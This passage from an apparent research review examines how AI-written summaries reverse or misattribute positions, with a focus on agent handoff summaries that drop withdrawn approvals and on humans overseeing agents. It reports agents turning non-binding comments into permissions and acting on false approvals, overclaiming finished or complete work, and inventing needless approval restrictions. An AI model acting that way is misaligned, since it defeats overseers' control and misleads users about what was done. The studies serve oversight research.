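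The two methods picked groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%, so the under-representation doesn't depend on one definition of a minority. The size of the gap is less certain because the trained model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, though this was higher than the best general-purpose model's 0.20 or so. The trained model may also give low scores to vague opinions because they are hard to match with anything in a summary.

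Neither group is the same as the losing side of a vote. For tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and neutral people, so it found rare arguments rather than rare positions. The study is therefore good evidence that summaries neglect unusual views, but it doesn't show how often they leave out opponents or report them as supporters.

Human review may not recover a rare view that the tool missed. The Department for Transport asks officials to read a random sample of responses and look for missed themes. In its worked example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, a sample of 120 is enough to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme. But the calculation assumes that each theme occurs in at least 5% of responses. If 1% of people (50 of the 5,000) raise an objection, there is a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) that none of them will be in the sample. Officials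 would then depend on the tool's separate search for rare but important points, which they also review, to find the objection.

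## Summaries of what AI agents did

A single line in the record of an AI agent's work, such as "please hold off on that", may be all that makes the next action unauthorised, whereas losing one objection out of thousands rarely changes the outcome of a consultation. A summary that omits the instruction can mislead both the person reviewing the work and the agent.

Agents need handoff summaries because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, the program that runs the agent asks a model for a summary when the window is nearly full, then discards the history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model no longer receives whatever the summary leaves out. Human reviewers need summaries because they don't have time to read the full record of a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment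 in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that work on their own for hours, days or even weeks.

### What a handoff summary loses

An agent can recover some of what a summary omits by re-reading its files. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), goals and progress survive for that reason, but rules that exist only in the conversation cannot be recovered this way. Of three such rules, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries in another test kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate step preserved most of them, so the loss probably comes more from rewriting the text than from shortening it.

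A summary that omits "don't email customers" can still be faithful, but the next instance will act as if nobody had said it.

A summary's position can also give it more authority than it deserves. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic handoffs in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the summary took the place of the user's request. Any safeguard that reads the request to determine what the user has authorised then reads a model's account of it instead. The effect is close to misattribution, even though no sentence names the wrong person.

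### Permissions are stances

"Approved", "refused" and "approved, then withdrawn" are positions that particular people hold towards particular actions. Suppose an agent may delete a customer's record only if Ito, the manager, approves:

| In the log | May the agent delete record 12? | A faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ito: "Yes, delete record 11." | No, the approval covers another record | Ito approved the deletions. |
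| Ito: "No, keep record 12." | No | Ito has dealt with record 12. |
| Ito: "Yes, delete record 12." Later: "I take that back." | No | Ito approved deleting record 12. |
| Roy, a colleague: "You don't need approval for that." | No, the decision is Ito's | Deleting record 12 needs no approval. |

The third error resembles the one about Bell in the invented meeting, but it matters more because an agent that needs current approval must treat a withdrawn approval as a refusal. The fourth error omits the speaker's name, which was the only sign that the speaker had no authority to decide.

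### How often summaries invent permissions

Chu measured how often agents write such errors into their own handoff summaries. The agents did invented office tasks, such as correcting customer records, publishing reports and fixing code. Each task had a permission ledger listing which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to a named person's approval. It also had a log of events, such as refusals and withdrawals, and a tempting action that the agent was not allowed to take. The agent wrote a summary at a fixed step or when it tried to finish. The next instance received only that summary and the standing instructions, without the user's original request.

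Chu looked for two kinds of error in the summaries. An unsupported authorisation is a statement that an action is approved or allowed when the ledger and the log show that it isn't. An unsupported restriction is a statement that an action needs approval, or is forbidden, when the agent was free to take it. A program flagged suspicious sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the flagged summaries in two separate runs, and an error counted only if both runs confirmed it.

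The main results come from two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on tasks that Chu had kept apart while developing the method. (A third, Qwen3-14B, took part only in the development tasks.) Larger models later did the same tasks as an exploratory check:

| Model | Summaries | With an unsupported restriction | With an unsupported authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
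| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,126 | 15 (1.3%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,076 | 18 (1.7%) | 10 (0.9%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,130 | 3 (0.3%) | 0 |

These rates are low, but a long run may involve many handoffs. If each summary independently had a 1.3% chance of containing a false approval, the chance that at least one of 20 summaries contained one would be 1 − 0.987²⁰, or about 23%. Ordinary work may present fewer opportunities for this error than these tasks, which Chu designed around permissions.

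The true rates in the experiment may also be higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program did not flag. In a check of 60 items, a human reader found 18 errors, while the two AI readers had confirmed seven. The human reader was an author of the study and knew its hypotheses, but a second person who read half the items mostly agreed.

Chu traced the origin of 42 false authorisations from the two smaller models. In 18 cases, someone had approved the action and then withdrawn the approval, and 13 of those summaries did not mention the withdrawal. In 21 cases, the model had turned a comment from someone with no authority to approve, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron is a program that runs scheduled jobs), into permission. The other three had neither origin. These proportions partly reflect which events the tasks contained, so they do not show which errors are most common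 in practice.

Agents that store notes for later tasks have a related problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, rewriting the notes could keep a claim but drop the limits its source had put on its use.

### Ben Mehta's approval

In one task, gpt-oss-20b needed approval for a rename. Ben Mehta approved it at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3, but the agent's summary included the sentence "Ben Mehta approved but added a condition: only once the maintenance window opens".

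The sentence correctly identifies the person and his initial approval, but it replaces his withdrawal with a condition. An agent that reads it may take it as permission to go ahead once the window opens. The stance scale used earlier would miss this error because it scores both withdrawn and conditional approval as 0, even though only conditional approval allows the agent to proceed later.

To test whether the false sentence affected what happened next, Chu restored the task to the handoff and reran the next instance. With the original summary, the instance carried out the rename in two of four runs. It did so in none when neutral filler about routine notes replaced the false sentence, and in all four when the filler replaced a different sentence. Four runs are too few to interpret the difference between two and four, so the argument depends on the combined results from all the cases.

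### Removing the false approvals

Chu first replayed 30 of the 42 cases. With the original summaries, the agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. Replacing the false approvals with filler reduced this to 7, while replacing other sentences resulted in 25. Agents that received the full history instead of a summary took no unauthorised actions.

The statistical test counts the cases in which the rate of unauthorised actions went down and those in which it went up. It fell in ten and rose in none. If each change were a coin toss, a result this one-sided would occur with probability

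2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002.

However, Chu combined two sets of replays after seeing the results. In each set alone, five cases improved and none got worse, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.063). In the remaining 12 cases, unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, which could easily be chance. All ten cases that improved in the first two sets came from gpt-oss-20b and only four task designs. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that a false approval can cause an unauthorised action, but weak evidence of how often one will.

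A separate test suggests that adding correct information to a summary is not enough to offset a false statement in it. When Chu inserted a false approval into accurate summaries, agents took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions but keeping the false sentence reduced this only to 42 runs, while replacing the false sentence reduced it to one.

### Invented restrictions and the tests that failed

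An invented restriction is less dangerous than a false approval, but it makes an agent interrupt people with needless requests. When filler replaced the invented restrictions on the development tasks, the share of runs in which the next instance asked for confirmation fell from 98% to 59%. Chu then ran a test on new tasks, specified in advance, which failed to confirm the effect. The number of runs with requests fell only from 126 to 119 out of 148 (p = 0.58).

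In a second planned test, on fresh versions of those tasks, the number fell from 121 to 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027). But Chu planned this test after the first had failed, and the result is not significant if either of two groups of cases is left out. Chu also suspected that the effect depended on when the agent wrote the summary, but a third planned test did not support this (p = 0.11).

The most likely explanation is that the new tasks produced a different kind of restriction. In one task, the agent was allowed to publish to "release-notes", but it asked for permission to publish to "release notes for version 4.2". The system rejected the request because the target was wrong. The summary then included an instruction for the next instance to get explicit approval before publishing. Deleting this instruction didn't help, because the next instance still didn't know the right target. It asked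 for confirmation in all four runs with or without the instruction, and in none when the summary included the true permission. Most invented restrictions in the new tasks followed a rejected request.

Chu had more success changing the standing instructions, which included the sentence "Some actions need approval." In 46 of 64 development cases, the agent had linked the action to approval in its reasoning, often as a guess, before it wrote the summary. Chu replaced that sentence with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it." The share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the new ones. Both tests were planned, and both drops were far too large to be due to chance.

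Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence is safe only where someone has written down every approval the agent needs, as was true of these tasks but may not be in an office. It also reduced false approvals only slightly, from 23 to 18 on the new tasks.

All the main results come from small models, and the agents may have relied on their summaries more than usual because they couldn't see the original request. Twelve summaries from gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B contained false approvals, and none led to an unauthorised action. But 11 of the 12 came from a single task, in which gpt-oss-20b seldom acted on a false approval either, so they don't show that larger models are safer. Errors of this kind also occur outside such experiments. Chu cites reports by OpenAI that summaries from its training runs sometimes contained invented restrictions or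 instructions to hide failures.

### Agents' reports to people

People who delegate a task to an agent usually read the report it writes at the end. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with the logs of the same sessions, which developers had chosen to make public. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported.

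The scores that Yang and colleagues published for their automatic checker imply that about a fifth of some 2,400 checkable claims were unfaithful. Reports averaged nearly six claims each, so if errors had occurred independently, roughly 70% of reports would have contained at least one. The actual share was about half that, so errors tended to occur together in the same reports. Most reports had none, and 57 had three or more.

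The researchers also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Another 8% attributed real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, one agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but the system was still running the previous version. These percentages cover only errors that users noticed, so subtler ones are probably under-represented.

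A checker with access to the agent's log can find many of the unfaithful claims in a summary. Yang and colleagues built one with GPT-6 Astra that caught 87% of them, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. False alarms were a smaller problem than they would be in checking minutes for reversed positions, which are much rarer than unfaithful claims were in these summaries.

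Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a simpler claim: that the agent had read everything it was asked to review. They gave 12 models sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how much they had covered. The files fitted within every model's context window, so lack of space was not an excuse. Reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. The researchers had also planted defects in the files:

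| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects it failed to report |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files without saying so | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Among incomplete reviews, the share that claimed to be complete or did not mention the gap ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, only false claims of completeness are errors. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of these, at 10% of its incomplete reviews, but it did not mention the gap in another 66%, which could mislead an overseer just as badly.

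These rates would probably be lower for everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues used only five sets of files and made them large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem. They also used an LLM to judge what each report claimed. The researchers suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, which would explain why models rarely mention gaps unless asked, but they did not test this.

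Agents' final reports seem to err towards claiming success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that did not match the record, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial work was wrong. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in Yang and colleagues' classification. A reviewer with little time should therefore check reports of completed work first.

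Evidence is mixed on whether inaccurate reports by coding agents are a growing problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate reports by the agent featured in 23% of these episodes. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. However, the rise was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Inaccurate reports were more common in command-line sessions, and these sessions became more frequent, which may explain part of the rise.

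### Records for later audits

An organisation may also want to check old runs against a new rule. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested whether one model can condense each log once, before anyone knows the rule, and another can then judge the run from this record alone. On all eight sets of rules in the main test, a small model did at least as well reading a prose record as reading the full log, and on four it did significantly better. Condensing a log can therefore help a reader who would otherwise lose track, as people did in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, though all the readers in this test were models.

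The format of the records greatly affected how much detail they kept. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. Prose records kept that detail with the action in 71% of cases, compared with 30% for records with seven fixed headings. One record with fixed headings reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out an amount needed to apply a spending rule.

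In a set of telephone-support tasks, both the customer and the agent could change settings, but the records often listed the customer's actions without saying who took them. This can lead an auditor to blame the agent for something the customer did, and it caused most of the false alarms about a rule on roaming. A larger model that read the full logs flagged none of those runs.

The records also did worse when a rule depended on what a message said. Reading the full log was more accurate for two such rules, including a ban on sharing private information. An auditor using the records would probably have the same difficulty telling whether someone refused a request, since that also depends on what a message said.

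### Refusals and hidden reasoning

Studies of agents' final reports mostly measure claims about finished work. The closest figure on permissions comes from Tang and colleagues, who found that in 28% of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically while reporting that it had met the developer's condition. These instructions include technical requirements as well as limits on what the agent may do. None of the studies above measures how often agents tell a person that an action was approved when the approver had refused it or changed their mind. Chu's rates come closest, but they concern notes that an agent writes for itself. Research on tying reviews to evidence in the log, such as *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), could provide a way to measure this.

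Even less is known about summaries of a model's reasoning, which might show an overseer that the model considered a forbidden action and rejected it. Anthropic and OpenAI show users a condensed version, usually written by a separate model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's displayed summaries were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning, and that one kept only a closing passage about how to format the answer. A summary's length does not show whether it presents a rejected plan as the chosen one. To measure that, researchers would need the full reasoning, which the companies do not normally release.

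## How wrong summaries affect the people who rely on them

A wrong summary weakens oversight only if someone acts on it. The argument that this happens has four steps:

1. Summaries sometimes reverse a position or credit it to the wrong person.
2. Some of those errors concern a position that a decision depends on.
3. Overseers seldom notice the errors before they decide.
4. So some decisions rest on positions that nobody held.

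The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Overseers could miss nine errors in ten and still catch every one that matters, because a surprising position on an important question invites a second look. The argument works only if overseers also miss errors that would change their decisions. Writing it as a product of three probabilities makes this explicit:

share of decisions misled = e × d × u

Here e is the probability that a summary reverses or misattributes a position, d is the probability that such an error would change the decision, and u is the probability that the overseer fails to notice it in time.

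If e = 2%, d = 25% and u = 80%, the product is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.004, or four decisions in a thousand. These three values are illustrative, and none of them was measured. Values of 0.5%, 10% and 50% would give one decision in 4,000, and values of 10%, 50% and 90% would give 45 in a thousand. It is therefore much easier to argue that summaries mislead some overseers than to estimate how many.

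### How often an error could change a decision

Outright contradictions seem to be a small share of the errors in summaries. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) counted about 9,700 faults in meeting summaries, of which 114 were contradictions and 131 were changes in certainty. About nine in ten were invented facts or claims missing from the study's list of reference facts, and some of those missing claims may have been accurate. The study had no separate category for misattribution. The pattern is similar for news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) had a language model check 41,331 summaries from three web browsers and found that the articles supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%.

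The value of d is much less certain, because these studies didn't track whether errors affected decisions. The closest measurement is of AI agents, which took fewer unauthorised actions when Chu removed false approvals from their handoff summaries. There is some evidence that summaries influence people too. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which people were far more interested in a product after reading an AI-generated summary than after reading one by a human reviewer. However, saying you would buy a product is very different from approving a release.

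The value also depends on how the decision is made. An error about Chen's position could easily change the outcome if Chen must approve a system before it is released, but it almost certainly won't if Chen is one of 2,000 people answering a consultation.

### Readers who saw the event themselves

Someone who attended a meeting should be well placed to spot a false line in its minutes. Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested something similar with video in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). They used two nearly identical animated clips, about 25 seconds long, in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. One clip has a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield (give way) sign.

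Researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarize each video clip factually and neutrally, five times per model. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 mistakes, and that 12 added things that weren't in the video. Nineteen did not mention the car hitting the pedestrian. One stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road.

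This sample is tiny and covers essentially one scene. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) reports a broader test of 120 clips, in which 55% of the summaries had no factual errors and 64% covered everything legally relevant. These results are still poor, but they suggest that the missing collision is not typical.

In the memory experiment, 328 people watched one of the clips and read a summary of it one or two days later. Sim and colleagues had edited AI-written summaries so that some named the right sign and others the wrong one. Participants then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Those who had read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one.

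The 39-point gap combines two effects, because an accurate summary reminds people of the right answer and a misleading one steers them away from it. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference between 44.8% and 50% could be chance, though SmarterArticles calls 44.8% worse than a coin toss. Some participants may also have remembered the sign but trusted the summary over their memory. The outcome for an overseer is the same either way, because more than half of the people who saw the event and then read a false account of it gave the wrong answer.

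*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that participants accepted the false detail equally often whether they were told that an AI or a person had written the summary. People who trusted AI less were no less likely to accept it.

The design follows a 1978 study by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, who showed people slides of a car accident and later gave some of them false information about a traffic sign. According to SmarterArticles, the false information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than just after the slides. If the same is true of meeting minutes, reading them on the morning of a decision is riskier than reading them on the day of the meeting.

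These findings concern video and memory, not transcripts, and people may remember a colleague's refusal better than an incidental detail like a road sign. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, used text, which is closer to an overseer's situation. Their 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired participants' memory and changed how they judged the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

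Readers can resist such errors to some extent. Spearing and colleagues found that looking for mistakes, or watching an officer's body-camera footage, largely reduced the effects. Their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), makes the weaker claim that the protection is partial.

General scepticism about AI seems to help less. In *First Impressions* (2026), people said they preferred user reviews to AI summaries, but the summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they ranked it the more influential source. Readers may not even notice that a machine wrote a summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some participants were wrong about whether their search results had included an AI summary, perhaps because the label was small.

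### Readers who could check the source

Most overseers weren't present for the events a summary describes, but many could check it against the record. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when they can check an AI's answers but doing so takes effort. In the study, 917 people answered questions about short and long YouTube videos. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, began giving plausible but wrong answers.

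The results for the long videos, which lasted one to five minutes, were as follows:

| Assistant | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% correct | 50% correct |
| Helpful | 93% correct | 85% correct |
| Deceiving | 81% correct | about 20% correct |

Participants mostly resisted the false answers when they had watched the relevant part of the video and mostly accepted them when they hadn't. In the deceptive round, they answered 60% of the questions about long videos without watching that part. Their confidence averaged around 4.5 out of 5 with or without an assistant, so it was no guide to whether they had been misled. Participants chose whether to watch, so the more careful ones may have done better for other reasons too. But Møller and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, and the false answers affected even the people who watched.

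Overseers of AI agents also have a record they can check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people check it, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its display lists every action and briefly summarizes each group of steps.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the order in the browser showed two.

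In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the results of finished runs were correct. They could also open the full log.

| Summary | Accuracy when the result was wrong | Accuracy when the result was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

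Each design was tested on different tasks, so they can only be compared roughly. The participants' explanations are more revealing. People who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed the most about the process, and participants who saw it were the least accurate at judging wrong results. Many summaries of agents' work describe the plan, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

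For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that linked the checklist to the log and screenshots. Participants judged 48 results with it and 48 with a version of the old display. They judged 77.1% of results correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of only two judgements. When they correctly identified a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one.

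The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The new interface therefore didn't help them catch more errors, and the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct results. But when they accepted a wrong result, the new interface raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that rows of green ticks may have contributed, because some marked requirements that the agent had not met. With 12 participants, the change in speed could be due to chance, and the change in confidence only just exceeds what chance could explain.

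These people missed 46% of the errors even though checking was their only job and half of the results were wrong. An official who has other work to do, and sees an error in only one summary out of fifty, would probably miss more. But a wrong price may take several searches to uncover, while a reversed position may be obvious to anyone who reads the right line of a transcript. The 80% in the illustration is a guess that allows for both possibilities.

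### Human note-takers also make mistakes

Minute-takers reversed and misattributed positions long before language models existed, so the relevant question is whether AI summaries mislead overseers more often than the human-written summaries they replace.

Evidence on the relative quality of human and AI summaries is mixed. In Australia's 2024 trial, staff summaries of submissions scored far higher than those by a now-obsolete model. Doctors' summaries also drew fewer broad conclusions than those by the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested. But in *Using AI to Summarize US Presidential Campaign TV Advertisement Videos, 1952-2012* (2025), specialists rated AI transcripts and summaries at least as highly as those by human research assistants, and often higher.

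*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) suggests that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Experts tried to tell a specialist's summary from those written by three models, and succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts. Some recognised the human summaries by typing and grammar errors, while others recognised the AI ones by mistakes they thought no human would make, such as a summary describing itself as a systematic review.

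None of these studies measures how often people reverse or misattribute positions when they take minutes, so the AI error rate can't yet be compared with a human one. Sim and colleagues' experiment does support the objection, because readers were misled just as easily when they thought a person had written the summary. Loftus's participants were also misled, decades before AI summaries existed. The weakness lies in how people use second-hand accounts, whether a person or an AI writes them.

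AI still changes the situation in two ways. Overseers can ask a human minute-taker, who was usually in the room, what Chen meant, whereas a model can only reread the transcript, if someone has kept it. AI also makes summaries so easy to produce that organisations summarise meetings and logs that nobody would have summarised before. Even if each summary were as accurate as a person's, more errors could mislead overseers, though they would also learn about much that they would otherwise have missed.

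### Without summaries, overseers would read less

Another objection is that few overseers would read 50,000 consultation responses or a log of 13 million tokens, so without an imperfect summary they may know almost nothing about the contents.

The figures from Møller and colleagues give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose an assistant is wrong about 2% of questions, and that people who don't watch the video are right 85% of the time when it is accurate and 20% when it isn't. Overall they would be right in

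0.98 × 85% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 84%

of cases. Someone who wouldn't have watched the video anyway gains about 34 percentage points. Someone who would have watched it, but now relies on the assistant instead, loses two or three. By the same calculation, the assistant would have to be wrong more than half the time before it left non-watchers worse off.

This strongly supports summarising material that nobody would otherwise read, but gives weaker support for summarising a ten-page board paper, which a director could read in full. The calculation also gives every question equal weight, but a director could know 84% of the facts and be wrong about the one that decides the vote.

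Studies of learning support the same conclusion. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read AI summaries of historical events did better on knowledge tests than people who read Wikipedia or blog posts by experts. But Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, in which people who used chatbot digests learned faster than people who searched the web but gained shallower knowledge and fewer concrete facts. These findings are compatible because a good summary can be better than another ready-made account and still be a poor substitute for working through the sources.

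### Large numbers can hide errors or cancel them

A third objection is that many decisions depend on totals, which can survive mistakes about individuals. Suppose 45% of respondents support a proposal and 55% oppose it. If a tool puts 10% of each side in the wrong group, reported support is

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 46%,

and the majority is still against. In a two-way split like this one, errors that affect both sides at the same rate never reverse the majority unless they affect more than half of the responses.

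The protection disappears if the errors run in one direction. If the tool records 10% of opponents as supporters but makes no mistakes about supporters, reported support rises from 45% to 50.5%, a false majority. A single model's errors could well be lopsided, because the same biases affect every summary it writes. In the study of web browsers, AI summaries were on average less negative and less politically biased than the articles. A similar tendency in a consultation could make angry objections look like mild reservations.

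Totals also do not protect against a wrong summary when one person's position settles the matter. If a release needs Chen's approval, or only Ito can authorise a deletion, the decision may depend on a single sentence in a summary. If that sentence is wrong, no other responses can outweigh it.

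## Safeguards that preserve who said what

When a decision depends on one person's position, the overseer needs to be able to get quickly from the summary to that person's words. Instructions to the model help only sometimes. Asking for accuracy made science summaries less accurate, while a precise wording change reduced the restrictions that agents invented. In both cases, a reader could not tell from a single summary whether the instruction had worked. Most other safeguards keep part of the record next to the summary so someone can compare them.

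### Linking each sentence to its source

The simplest safeguard is to link each sentence of the summary to the source line it is based on. This works best against misattribution. An overseer who follows the link from "Dahl won't approve the release" and finds Chen speaking will see the mistake at once.

After a summary is written, a separate program can link its sentences to the source text. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where did you get that?* for analysts, who cannot report anything without knowing its source. For each summary sentence, their program found the three source sentences closest in meaning. Three people then judged whether the linked text supported the summary sentence and, separately, whether any of it refuted the sentence.

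GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries in two ways. It either summarised the whole text freely or reworded an extract that an older program had copied out. The table shows the share of judgements that found a refutation:

| Material | Reworded extract | Free summary |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Cyber-threat reports, general analysts | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Cyber-threat reports, specialists | 8.9% | 10.0% |
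| Posts and news about disasters | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Each percentage rests on only 90 judgements, so the gap for news is 5 refutations against 12. The three general analysts also disagreed widely, marking 16, 3 and 0 refutations. The reworded extracts had an advantage with the news articles, because their links could point only to the extract, which was typically about five sentences long. A short extract has less room for a conflicting sentence, but its links could never lead to a withdrawal elsewhere in the article.

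Many of the refutations arose because the linked sentence was about a related topic or described a time when the facts were different, not because the summary was wrong. The real mistakes included changing "likely" to "highly likely" and describing one of four alleged masterminds of an attack as the only one.

The conflicts over time matter most to an overseer, because Bell's change of mind is one of them. The program would probably have linked line 7, since it also mentions Bell's support and 1 March. Someone who has to look for a refutation in the three linked lines may then notice the withdrawal there.

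The model can also insert the links as it writes. In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) gave every source sentence an eight-character code and trained a model to put the right code after each claim. The training texts were mostly German and included parliamentary papers. A program can then confirm that each code belongs to a real sentence. An LLM judge found no unsupported facts in 90.5% of the summaries, the same share as for the original model, so the links did not make the summaries more accurate. The new model did cover the main points far more often (60% against 13%).

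### Why a real link can still mislead

A check that every link is real would miss two errors in the invented summary. "Bell supported the date" can link to line 2, which supports the claim but omits the later withdrawal. The claim that Dahl called a limited trial unreasonable can link to line 6, which has all the same important words plus the "n't" missing from the summary. An overseer who reads line 6 will catch the error about Dahl, but reading line 2 will only make the error about Bell seem better supported.

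Attaching a quotation instead of a link saves the overseer a click, but a quotation, like a link, may not support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from official guidelines and copy a supporting quotation after each claim. A program checked the wording of the quotations, and an LLM judge decided whether they backed every part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

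Most of these gaps came from quoting too little. In one case, Opus gave the week of pregnancy in which to start aspirin, but the quotation did not mention the week. When a judge searched the guideline sections Opus had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Less often, in 40 of its 645 quoted claims, Opus made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did, which is more worrying for an overseer.

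Only two of roughly 7,000 quoted claims from all the models were outright contradictions. That is encouraging, since a model that has to copy out "I wouldn't call a limited trial unreasonable" may be less likely to report the opposite. But the judge was given only the claim and its quotation, so it would have passed a position that the source later withdrew. Guidelines also seldom retract in one section what they recommend in another, whereas people in meetings do take back what they said earlier.

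Leaving the comparison to an automatic judge is risky, because judges are poor at noticing when a claim has been made slightly stronger. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, built 198 pairs of claims that cite the same passage, which supports only one of them. For example, one passage states that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the unsupported claim states that they were. Four recent models failed to score the supported claim higher in 47.2% of comparisons. When the instructions asked about the strength of the claim, the figure fell to 24.5%. Ties counted as failures, so the judges did not necessarily prefer the unsupported claim.

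A simple program that lowered a claim's score when it lost words such as "may" failed on 23.2% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues had designed it around the kinds of change in their test, so it would do worse elsewhere. But a similar program could, with little computation, flag any summary sentence that lacks a "not", "unless" or "might" found in the linked line. It would catch the errors about Dahl's double negative and Evans's estimate, but it would also flag many harmless rewordings.

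Links may also make readers less careful. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which more citations made an answer seem more credible, whether or not the citations supported it. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface may have had a similar effect.

### A table before the prose

A model can also fill in a table of positions before it writes any prose. Each row gives the speaker, the position, any condition or doubt, and the exact words. The table is meant especially to prevent lost conditions and misattribution of relayed opinions, because an empty cell reminds the model to check who held a view and on what terms.

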